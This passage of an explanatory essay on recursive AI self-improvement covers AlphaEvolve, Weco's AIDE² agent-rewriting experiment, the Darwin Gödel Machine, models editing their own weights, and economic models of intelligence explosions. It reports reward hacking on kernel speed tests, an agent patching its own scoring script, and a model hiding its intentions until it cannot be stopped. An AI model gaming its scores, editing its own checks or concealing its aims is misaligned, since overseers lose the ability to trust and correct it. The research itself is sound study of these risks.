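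A model could supply its own scores from then on, but the results so far are discouraging. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models that reward themselves for confidence reinforce the mistakes they are most sure of. In another experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times with no outside information. They changed 55% less from one revision to the next by the end, and the later revisions mostly reworded earlier ones. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

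Models also have trouble with judgments that people can make. SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals, compares models' opinions with those of conference reviewers. All twelve leading models tested tended to overestimate how sound the research was.

### How far tests and results can carry the judgment

The opposing view is that people don't need to understand the work as long as something outside the AI keeps scoring it. Proof checkers and measurements of error on held-out text both provide such scores, and work that can be scored this way still counts as human-supervisable. Training on such work could therefore take AI far past human ability.

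For work that has no neat test, real-world results can also provide a check, such as whether a chip is faster or whether customers keep paying for a product. Anthropic adds that AI research seldom depends on a brilliant new idea. Most of it consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so the next question often comes from the last result.

A-Evolve-Training also offers some support for this view. Partway through, the system's development score kept reaching new highs while its external score didn't move. The system detected this and, without human intervention, began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. It could detect the mismatch only because it had the external score to compare with.

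Chen and colleagues rank such signals from most to least reliable: formal proofs, tests and other results of running code, trained judges, and a model's own confidence. In the papers they surveyed, self-improvement works best with the most reliable signals. The opposing view is therefore convincing when the goal is to make training cheaper or code faster, because good outside scores should remain available for a long time.

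It's less convincing when the question is whether the score still measures something worth having. Chen and colleagues call the failure to notice this "frame lock-in". A loop can have honest, accurate scores and keep pursuing a goal it should have dropped. People can replace the goal while they still understand the research. If the AI replaces it, the new goal needs a justification that doesn't come from the old scores. A Gödel machine's proof that the change serves the old goal doesn't help if the old goal was wrong.

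Real-world results can also come too late to correct a mistake. A company can fix a bad product after it loses customers, but a model that hides its intentions until nobody can stop it produces good results until then.

### Three cases

The conditions lead to different answers for a coding assistant in an AI laboratory, AlphaEvolve (Google's system for discovering algorithms), and a hypothetical model that trains its successor without help.

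| | Coding assistant | AlphaEvolve (2025) | Model that trains its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes what makes it capable | Only when it works on training or on its own harness | Indirectly, by making training more efficient | Yes |
| Later versions inherit the change | Yes, if it goes into the next model | Yes, while Google keeps using the code | Yes |
| New version is a better improver | Probably, but the assistant's contribution is unclear | Not established | Not guaranteed |
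| No step waits for a person | No | No | Only if it also sets goals and accepts results |
| Judgment stays sound without people | Untested, because people still judge | Untested, because people choose what to score | Unknown |

Much of a coding assistant's work doesn't make the assistant more capable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It was valuable, but it didn't improve Claude's abilities. Claude does help build its successor when it repairs the code that trains the next Claude.

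Later versions of Claude are also better at such work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. Nobody has determined how much of this gain came from Claude's own contributions and how much came from people, data and chips. Engineers still supply the goals, so the research is assisted or largely automated, depending on the project.

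In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The model then uses the best ones to write new candidates. Chen and colleagues report that its discoveries included faster code for multiplying matrices, better scheduling in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. They call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in training, so faster code for it helps Google train the models that a later AlphaEvolve can use.

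The size of the effect matters, though. Suppose a discovery of this kind shortens a 100-day training run by a day. Google could use that day for more training, but the resulting model would be so little better at finding the next discovery that an ignition test would probably not detect the difference. People also chose the problems and decided which programs to use. AlphaEvolve therefore automates only a part of the loop where results are easy to check.

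The third case is the one many people have in mind. TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* quotes an Anthropic co-founder who imagines telling a model to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do so. Even this might not be recursive self-improvement. If the successor writes better code and wins more customers but is no better at AI research, the process will not speed up. And if a person has to repeat the instruction each time, or decide whether the new model is better, the loop still depends on people. A successor that passed the ignition test and began the next round by itself would resolve both problems, but it might still not be better in the way people intended.

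### Improving people and AI together

Some researchers would rather keep people involved. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both from Meta, propose that companies build AI specifically to do research with people. They want new benchmarks and training data for collaboration at every stage, including choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors. They class AlphaEvolve as a system that modifies algorithms and list recursive self-improvement separately, as a vision that is still theoretical.

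Weston and Foerster argue that AI's coding ability improved so much because companies trained for it, and that companies could train for research collaboration in the same way. This is their answer to the objection that researchers already work with AI every day. They want AI to improve people's understanding while people improve the AI, and to raise the quality of research rather than the number of papers.

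Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer and faster than leaving AI to improve itself. The safety argument is stronger, because people who take part in each step have more chances to notice a bad direction. The speed argument depends on AI not yet being able to do the research alone, and the paper has no experiment that compares the two approaches. The claim about speed may have been true in December 2025, and it's probably still true for choosing questions. But each time AI learns to do a step well by itself, waiting for a person at that step slows the work, and a competitor that doesn't wait will move faster. Weston and Foerster themselves expect the end result to be a superintelligent system that can improve itself.

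Their proposal could still matter a great deal for how well people judge research. People who learn from AI and work with good AI reviewers could go on checking research for longer. But they would need to tell a correct explanation from one that is merely persuasive, and training an AI to satisfy its human partners could make that harder.

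## AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own code

Researchers can already test, on a small scale, whether an improved AI is better at making further improvements. Weco, the start-up that makes a research agent called AIDE (AI Engineer), tried this in 2026. Its system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent's harness and keeps the changes that make the agent better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDE² found seven improvements in eight days without human help. The researchers couldn't establish that the improved agent was also better at making improvements.

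### The two loops

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a metric to improve, such as a model's training code and the model's accuracy. The agent edits the code, runs it, sees a public score and decides what to try next. Once it has spent a fixed sum on tokens and compute, it submits one solution. Weco's software then scores that solution on private data the agent never saw.

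In the outer loop, the research agent is itself the code to improve. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their results, and rewrites the best version so far. The software runs the new version on every task several times and works out its grade, which is the average of its hidden scores:

*g*(*a*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r_T*) / *T*,

where *a* is the agent, *T* is the number of tasks and *r*₁ is the agent's hidden score on the first task. Suppose the best version scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on three tasks, for a grade of 0.70. A rewrite that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has a grade of 0.73, so it replaces the old version even though it is worse at the third task.

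Every version of the agent gets the same budget for a given task, because an agent that tries more solutions usually finds a better one, and the outer loop might otherwise select the most expensive agent. A higher grade therefore means more progress per dollar. Weco hides the deciding scores because agents might otherwise fit their solutions to them, as Anthropic's agents did in the weak-to-strong study. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public scores, so Weco would have accepted many of them if it had selected on those scores.

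Each task was to train a model, solve an optimisation problem like those in programming contests, or improve another agent's harness. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, because testing a rewrite costs far more than proposing one. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

Throughout the main run, Weco used the same human-built agent in the outer loop to rewrite a simpler relative of that agent. The run therefore shows one agent repeatedly improving another. An improved agent took over the rewriting only later, in the ignition test.

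### Seven improvements in eight days

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Some didn't run, and the software accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent, developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two other complete runs, the software accepted two and four rewrites, so the loop can find improvements repeatedly, but seven was the most accepted in any of the three runs.

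Picking the highest of many noisy grades favours versions that got lucky. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Three of them resemble the selection tasks, namely ALE-Bench (long programming contest problems), MLE-Bench (data science competitions) and FML-Bench (tasks in realistic research code). The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, differs from the selection tasks and requires the agent to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. The researchers also measured reward hacking on a further set of tasks.

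| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-Bench (average improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 55% |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 39% |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 32% |
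| Weco's human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 39% |

The ± figures are standard errors. Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the improvement isn't just from fitting the selection tasks. Between steps 47 and 85, though, only the contest score clearly rose. On the weather task, both discovered agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical method in all three attempts, while the starting agent and Weco's agent found something comparable at most once.

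It is less clear that the discovered agents beat human engineering. Weco compared them with its own agent, so it had to show that this agent was a strong baseline. As evidence, it cites FML-Bench, where its agent scored above six others, although the margins among the leaders were small and the comparison left out the agent designed by the benchmark's makers. But the discovered agents only tied with Weco's agent on FML-Bench. Their largest win was on ALE-Bench, where Weco's agent did no better than the stripped-down version that the run started from. The claim to have overtaken two years of development is therefore well supported for contest problems, plausible for the weather task, and weak for the other two benchmarks.

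A better harness can make up for a weaker model. With $20 to spend on each contest problem, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the step-85 harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5. *Dalek* (2026) cites another study, which found that automatically rewriting harnesses doesn't consistently beat giving a model more compute for each task on the same budget. Weco's comparison with the starting agent doesn't address this, because it doesn't include a model that was just given more compute.

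To measure reward hacking, the researchers had the agents speed up kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and counted it as reward hacking if a kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. For example, a kernel that was three times as fast by itself but no faster in training would count. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for a lower rate.

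With only 38 cases, the step-85 agent's lead over Weco's agent amounts to about three kernels. The measure also can't distinguish a kernel that exploits the speed test from one that just doesn't work well elsewhere. The fall may have happened simply because the step-85 agent reminds its model in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide the score. The researchers did not determine which rewrites caused the fall.

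### What the system changed

One change concerned how the agent chooses what to work on. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts could descend from a single early idea. The step-85 agent has five strategies, including a cautious one and one that rewrites the code aggressively. It mostly chooses between them with UCB1, a standard rule for balancing what has worked against what it has hardly tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of

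average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number that used this strategy. Suppose that after 100 attempts, one strategy has an average of 0.70 from 50 attempts and another has 0.50 from five. Their values are about 1.13 and 1.86, so the agent tries the second. Every five steps, it also takes its best solution and continues it with a different strategy, which can get it past a dead end without throwing away good work. Agents in PostTrainBench hardly ever changed strategy by themselves, and here the harness makes the model do so.

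The agent's memory also changed. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt for a new idea or an improvement, and five of its FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt outgrew the model's context window. The step-85 agent included only a short summary, plus as many as three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its attempts had crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about a seventh as long as the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about a fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench, which left more money for experiments.

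Both ideas are familiar to people who build agents, but so are many ideas that the loop rejected, such as majority votes and separate populations of solutions that occasionally mix. The final code is also hard to interpret. It contains a rule against picking a solution with a lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that this rule had never changed the agent's choice.

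### What stayed fixed

The loop changed only the harness. The weights of both models, the tasks, the budgets, the grading formula and the rule that the highest grade wins all stayed the same. AIDE² meets the first two of the five conditions for recursive self-improvement, because it changes something that makes the agent capable and later versions inherit the change. The main run did not wait for a person at any step, but people at Weco had chosen in advance everything that stayed fixed, including the goal and the standard of judgment.

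*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classifies systems whose outer rules stay largely fixed as precursors to recursive self-improvement. Weco claims only Level 1 of self-improvement for AIDE², with Levels 2 and 3 still unproven, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?") by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026).

The agent could affect part of its scoring. On one task, the hidden scoring script crashed and lost all its results whenever a single test case failed. The step-85 agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues rightly point out that the system repaired the script instead of exploiting it, but an agent that can patch its scorer could also do so to inflate its grade. The patch may explain part of the rise in the grade, since a solution that failed one test case could now earn credit for the others. It can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

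### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues reason that a loop can overcome diminishing returns only if the agents it discovers pass the ignition test. To run the test, they used the step-47 agent, the best version after 50 steps, as the outer agent. For comparison, they also ran Weco's human-built agent in that role. Each had three independent runs of 50 steps, all starting from the step-47 agent's code, so the step-47 agent began its runs by rewriting its own code.

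The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with Weco's agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40, which could mean the step-47 agent needs fewer attempts. The researchers consider both comparisons inconclusive and say only that the step-47 agent is not obviously worse at the job.

The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the gaps of 0.004 to 0.007 that the researchers treat as noise, even after averaging over all the tasks. The same agent finds different solutions each time it attempts a task, and the score of a given solution can vary too. The outer loop magnifies this noise, because a rewrite that wins by luck becomes the version that every later rewrite builds on. Two runs with the same outer agent can therefore go in quite different directions.

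More runs would help, but Weco may need a great many. Suppose the final grades of identical runs typically differ from their average by 0.01, and one outer agent is really better by 0.005. Weco would need about 63 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. At the speed of the main run, 50 steps take four days, so the 126 runs would take about 500 days one after another. Running them in parallel would be faster but cost just as much. The researchers would also want to test the final agent of every run on the outside benchmarks, and they call the whole undertaking prohibitively expensive.

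Better statistics might not be enough. Both averages are very close to the 0.778 that the main run reached, so Gemini 3 Flash may be unable to do much better on these tasks and budgets, whichever agent writes its harness. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the general problem that progress stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. In that case, a better improver would reach the limit sooner but not exceed it. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar test with only two rounds of improvement per run instead of four, so that the comparison ends before progress levels off. Weco could likewise compare its outer agents after 10 or 20 steps, if it chose the number of steps before seeing the results.

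The step-47 agent also faced a demanding comparison, because it was measured against the agent that wrote all its improvements rather than the simple agent it descended from. Srikanth and colleagues report no run with the starting agent in the outer loop. Such a run could show whether five rewrites had made the agent better at improving agents than the starting agent was, even if it was still no better than Weco's.

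### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison of that kind a year earlier. Its system replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. A coding agent studies its failures on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version still runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The system usually picks agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive. A version that scores worse than its parent can therefore lead to a better one later, which happened twice in the ancestry of the best agent.

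Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed the same, and the system couldn't change how the archive worked.

In a control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications instead of handing the editing over to improved versions. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is better evidence of recursion than the AIDE² ignition test provides, because the improved agents were apparently better editors than the original. However, the original agent was also easier to improve on than the one in the AIDE² test, since it had only two basic tools and solved a fifth of the problems. And because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, skill at the benchmark should help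 directly.

The approach still works with stronger agents. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) ("Recursive self-improvement"), a newer comparison started from an agent that scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score to 86.7%. Another method, ELITE, reached 85.6% in roughly a ninth of the time because it combines promising changes without running every candidate on the benchmark. Such time savings could make it practical to repeat ignition tests. Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure that generates new agents, though *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that this doesn't make every rule for evaluating or accepting those agents editable.

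*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that a system that improves models by choosing how to train them worked better after the system itself was updated. The updated version added 7.2 points to a model's average score, compared with 4.9 for the original on the same budget. The updated version was better throughout, but gains from both shrank over successive rounds, falling to 1.4 and 0.7 points respectively by the fifth. The direct comparison covers only one system at one budget.

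### Models that edit their own weights

All the agents above worked on code they could read. Lermen argued that a language model can't improve its weights as directly, but two experiments from November 2026 suggest this is no longer entirely true. In both, a model with 27 billion weights examined its own weights and wrote small programs to change them, without any training.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a Qwen3.5 model its graded answers to mathematics problems and let it run itself up to 20 times. The model noticed that many of its answers ran out of tokens before it finished. In one session, it compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, found a direction *u* in which the two differed, and changed two matrices of weights *W* in an early layer to

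*W* − 0.05 *uuᵀW*.

This weakens what the layer writes in that direction by 5% and changes nothing else. On 490 problems that the model hadn't seen, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted one three times. The best submitted edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, mainly by increasing the same setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. With that change, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

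So the model had found and fixed a real fault in itself, but the gain is little evidence that it became better at mathematics. The advantage might shrink if answers were allowed to be longer. Each session also started again from the original weights, so an edited model never wrote the next edit, and the steady rise across sessions wasn't recursive.

Smaller models failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applied the method to agents that act in an environment and found the same pattern. Of four sizes, only the 27-billion-weight agent found an edit that held up.

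Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did let the edited model write the next edit. In each of five rounds, their Qwen3.8 model wrote eight candidate edits. Software tested each edit on 500 hidden problems, a safeguard modelled on AIDE², and kept the best one if it helped. The gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. The model answered each problem four times, so the third gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be luck. On a separate test, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75% over the five rounds, a little over half the total gain on the problems used for selection.

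Zhang and Li write that the editor improves together with the model it edits. To show this, they would need to run a second series in which the original model writes all the edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with their coding agent, but Zhang and Li report no such comparison. Their model inherited its own changes and kept making useful ones, but it may have been no better at editing than when it started.

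## Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

When Zhang and Li let a model edit its own weights for five rounds, the gains fell to zero by the last round. An AI company can improve far more than one set of weights, but it faces the same two opposing effects. Better AI gets more research done, while each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Economists' equations for these effects show when research would keep speeding up and when it would slow down again. The equations are simplest if AI does all of the research, a very different case from AI doing most of it.

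### Most of the research and all of it

Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in a project *s* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows what it gives if AI works 50 times as fast as people.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up of the project | Speed-up if AI took no time at all |
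|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 34 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 50 times | No limit |

When 90% of the work is automated, most of the project's time is spent waiting for people, so a faster AI hardly helps. Automating another 9% of the work makes the project four times as fast as it was at 90%.

The formula wrongly assumes that people would carry on as before. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if AI handles 95% of the tasks, all the researchers can move to the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much effort. Adding people speeds up a task, though less than proportionally. If AI does 90% of the work and ten times the staff make the rest go three times as fast, the project speeds up about 20 times instead of 8.5. A company can also replace some slow steps, for example by running many cheap experiments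 instead of asking an expert which one to run. But agents can also create work for people, such as code to review, which the formula leaves out too.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an upper limit that allows for some of this reorganising. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and has unlimited computing, research capacity can't exceed

*L* (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)),

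where *L* is the amount of human labour and *σ* is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is 0, nothing makes up for a missing task, and AI that does 90% of the tasks can multiply research capacity by at most 10. If *σ* is 0.5, the limit is 100. For any *σ* below 1 the limit is finite as long as people do some of the tasks, so growth slows down eventually unless AI keeps taking over more of them. Taking over more tasks isn't enough either. AI also has to get cheaper to run, which adds researchers in the way that population growth adds workers to an economy.

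### When AI does all of it

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

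In a more general version, the level of software *S* grows at a percentage rate proportional to

*R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*),

where *R* is research effort. The exponent *a* is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in step with *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*). Growth then accelerates only if *a*/*b* is more than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, or roughly how many times software doubles each time research effort doubles.

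Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first takes a month, which is Eth and Davidson's illustrative figure for the period just after full automation.

| | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.35, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% quicker | About 11% slower |
| First ten doublings | 7.5 months | 17 months |
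| Next ten doublings | 3.7 months | 47 months |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, so even research that is steadily slowing down could change AI enormously in a year and a half. In the first few months, an observer would also have trouble telling whether research was slowing down or speeding up.

The ratio determines whether research speeds up or slows down, but not by how much. Eth and Davidson also consider returns of 0.7, but in their example each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 11%. They ignore duplicated work, which makes *a* equal to 1 and *b* about 1.43.

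With returns of 1.2, software quality in the equation becomes infinite after about 15 months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that such growth normally meets friction long before then and flattens into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate the returns before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI.

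| Field | Estimated returns | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Computing needed for training, and number of authors publishing in the field |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of training data needed, and research effort |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of chess programs, and research effort |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of the solving programs, and research effort |
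| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 | Efficiency of the solving programs, and research effort |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Efficiency gains of 28% a year, and growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and degrees |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, because it is the closest to today's AI. They then raise their estimate to account for improvements that training efficiency doesn't measure, such as better harnesses and new abilities, and arrive at returns of 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and automated ones might not. These adjustments are mostly judgment, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

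Other estimates also leave the question open. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that the range of estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models includes values above and below 1. They consider the measures of both research effort and progress very poor. For example, a count of authors doesn't capture changes in the average researcher's ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate a value of about 1 for language models, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while staff and chips have also roughly tripled.

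The equations can make weak evidence look precise. A LessWrong reader made this complaint about a related forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, in which half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The complaint seems fair for this whole literature. The models are useful for working out what follows from an assumption, but they provide little evidence about which assumption is right.

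### Computing for experiments

The calculation so far assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour without adding chips raises research effort by only 46%. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of software would then take about 12% longer than the last, rather than 7% less time. For research to keep speeding up, *a*/*b* would have to be above 1.8.

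Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson think better software would reduce it. If someone finds a way to train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. This helps as long as such experiments remain informative. But if the leading models have also grown, researchers may need larger experiments, which would use up the saved compute.

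Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this by estimating how far labour can replace computing in research. They collected estimates of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, one for each company and year. If a company can easily replace staff with computing, it should use much more computing per person when chips get cheaper compared with staff. The companies did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ*, this time between labour and computing, at 2.58. Any value above 1 means that extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, so returns to research above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

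Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, counting how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford instead of how much computing. Those models had grown so fast that such experiments became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and then human researchers could have set one off by themselves. They find this implausible.

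The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are also unreliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for its final training runs. An error in this ratio could affect *σ* only if it changed over the years.

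Eth and Davidson mainly reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But Whitfill and Wu's model includes this kind of reduction in computing, and it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but the gain comes only once. For research to keep speeding up, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. AI researchers could also concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as improving harnesses, as AIDE² did, but they may run out of improvements sooner.

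Training takes time as well as chips. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 25% less, they will fit into eight months. A company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its runs, but that leaves less for making the models more capable. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from automated research to AI far beyond human ability one to three times as long.

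*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a speed limit from the same delay. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next generation of AI, and a generation takes six months. The effect of an improvement then can't double faster than about every ten months, however many researchers the company has. To go faster, the company has to shorten the generations or get more improvement from each one.

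### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their answer is yes, if the product of three numbers is more than 1: the returns to research, how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep self-improvement going, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

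The actual figure is probably lower than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. At 15% a point, that difference would imply a more than ninefold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that even the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in early 2026 amounts to only 9% a point.

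This comparison is sensitive to the inputs. The same paper cites an estimate that all software improvements together are worth a factor of ten each year, not three. If staff and chips still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is in staff productivity, and research also needs computing. Under Greenblatt's formula, that gain multiplies research effort by about 2.1, or 5% a point, which is below even the lower threshold. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before, estimates of the returns should come down.

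The feedback between early 2025 and early 2026 was therefore probably too weak, on average, for automated research to keep speeding itself up, though this is far from certain. The average is also a poor guide to the latest models, because a point of capability probably adds more to research now than it did when models could barely write code.

METR measured a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, but the company was adding staff and chips at the same time, so the doubling doesn't settle whether automated research would keep speeding itself up. Burtsev argues more generally that progress can be fast without being self-reinforcing, and that feedback can cross the threshold well before anyone notices an acceleration.

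In a METR note with the same title as a paper they co-wrote, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the paper's calibration very loose. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments and computing power for training, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### More chips and more money

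Chips won't stay fixed in practice. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two further kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Each kind of feedback may be too weak to overcome diminishing returns by itself, but together they may be strong enough. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on this kind of model, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

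In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth heads to infinity within six years when AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Taking over tasks that fast is a demanding condition, and so is fully automating software research, since the last few per cent of the work make such a large difference.

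This wider feedback would also be slower than feedback through software alone, because factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. Companies need permission to build them, too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The sceptics

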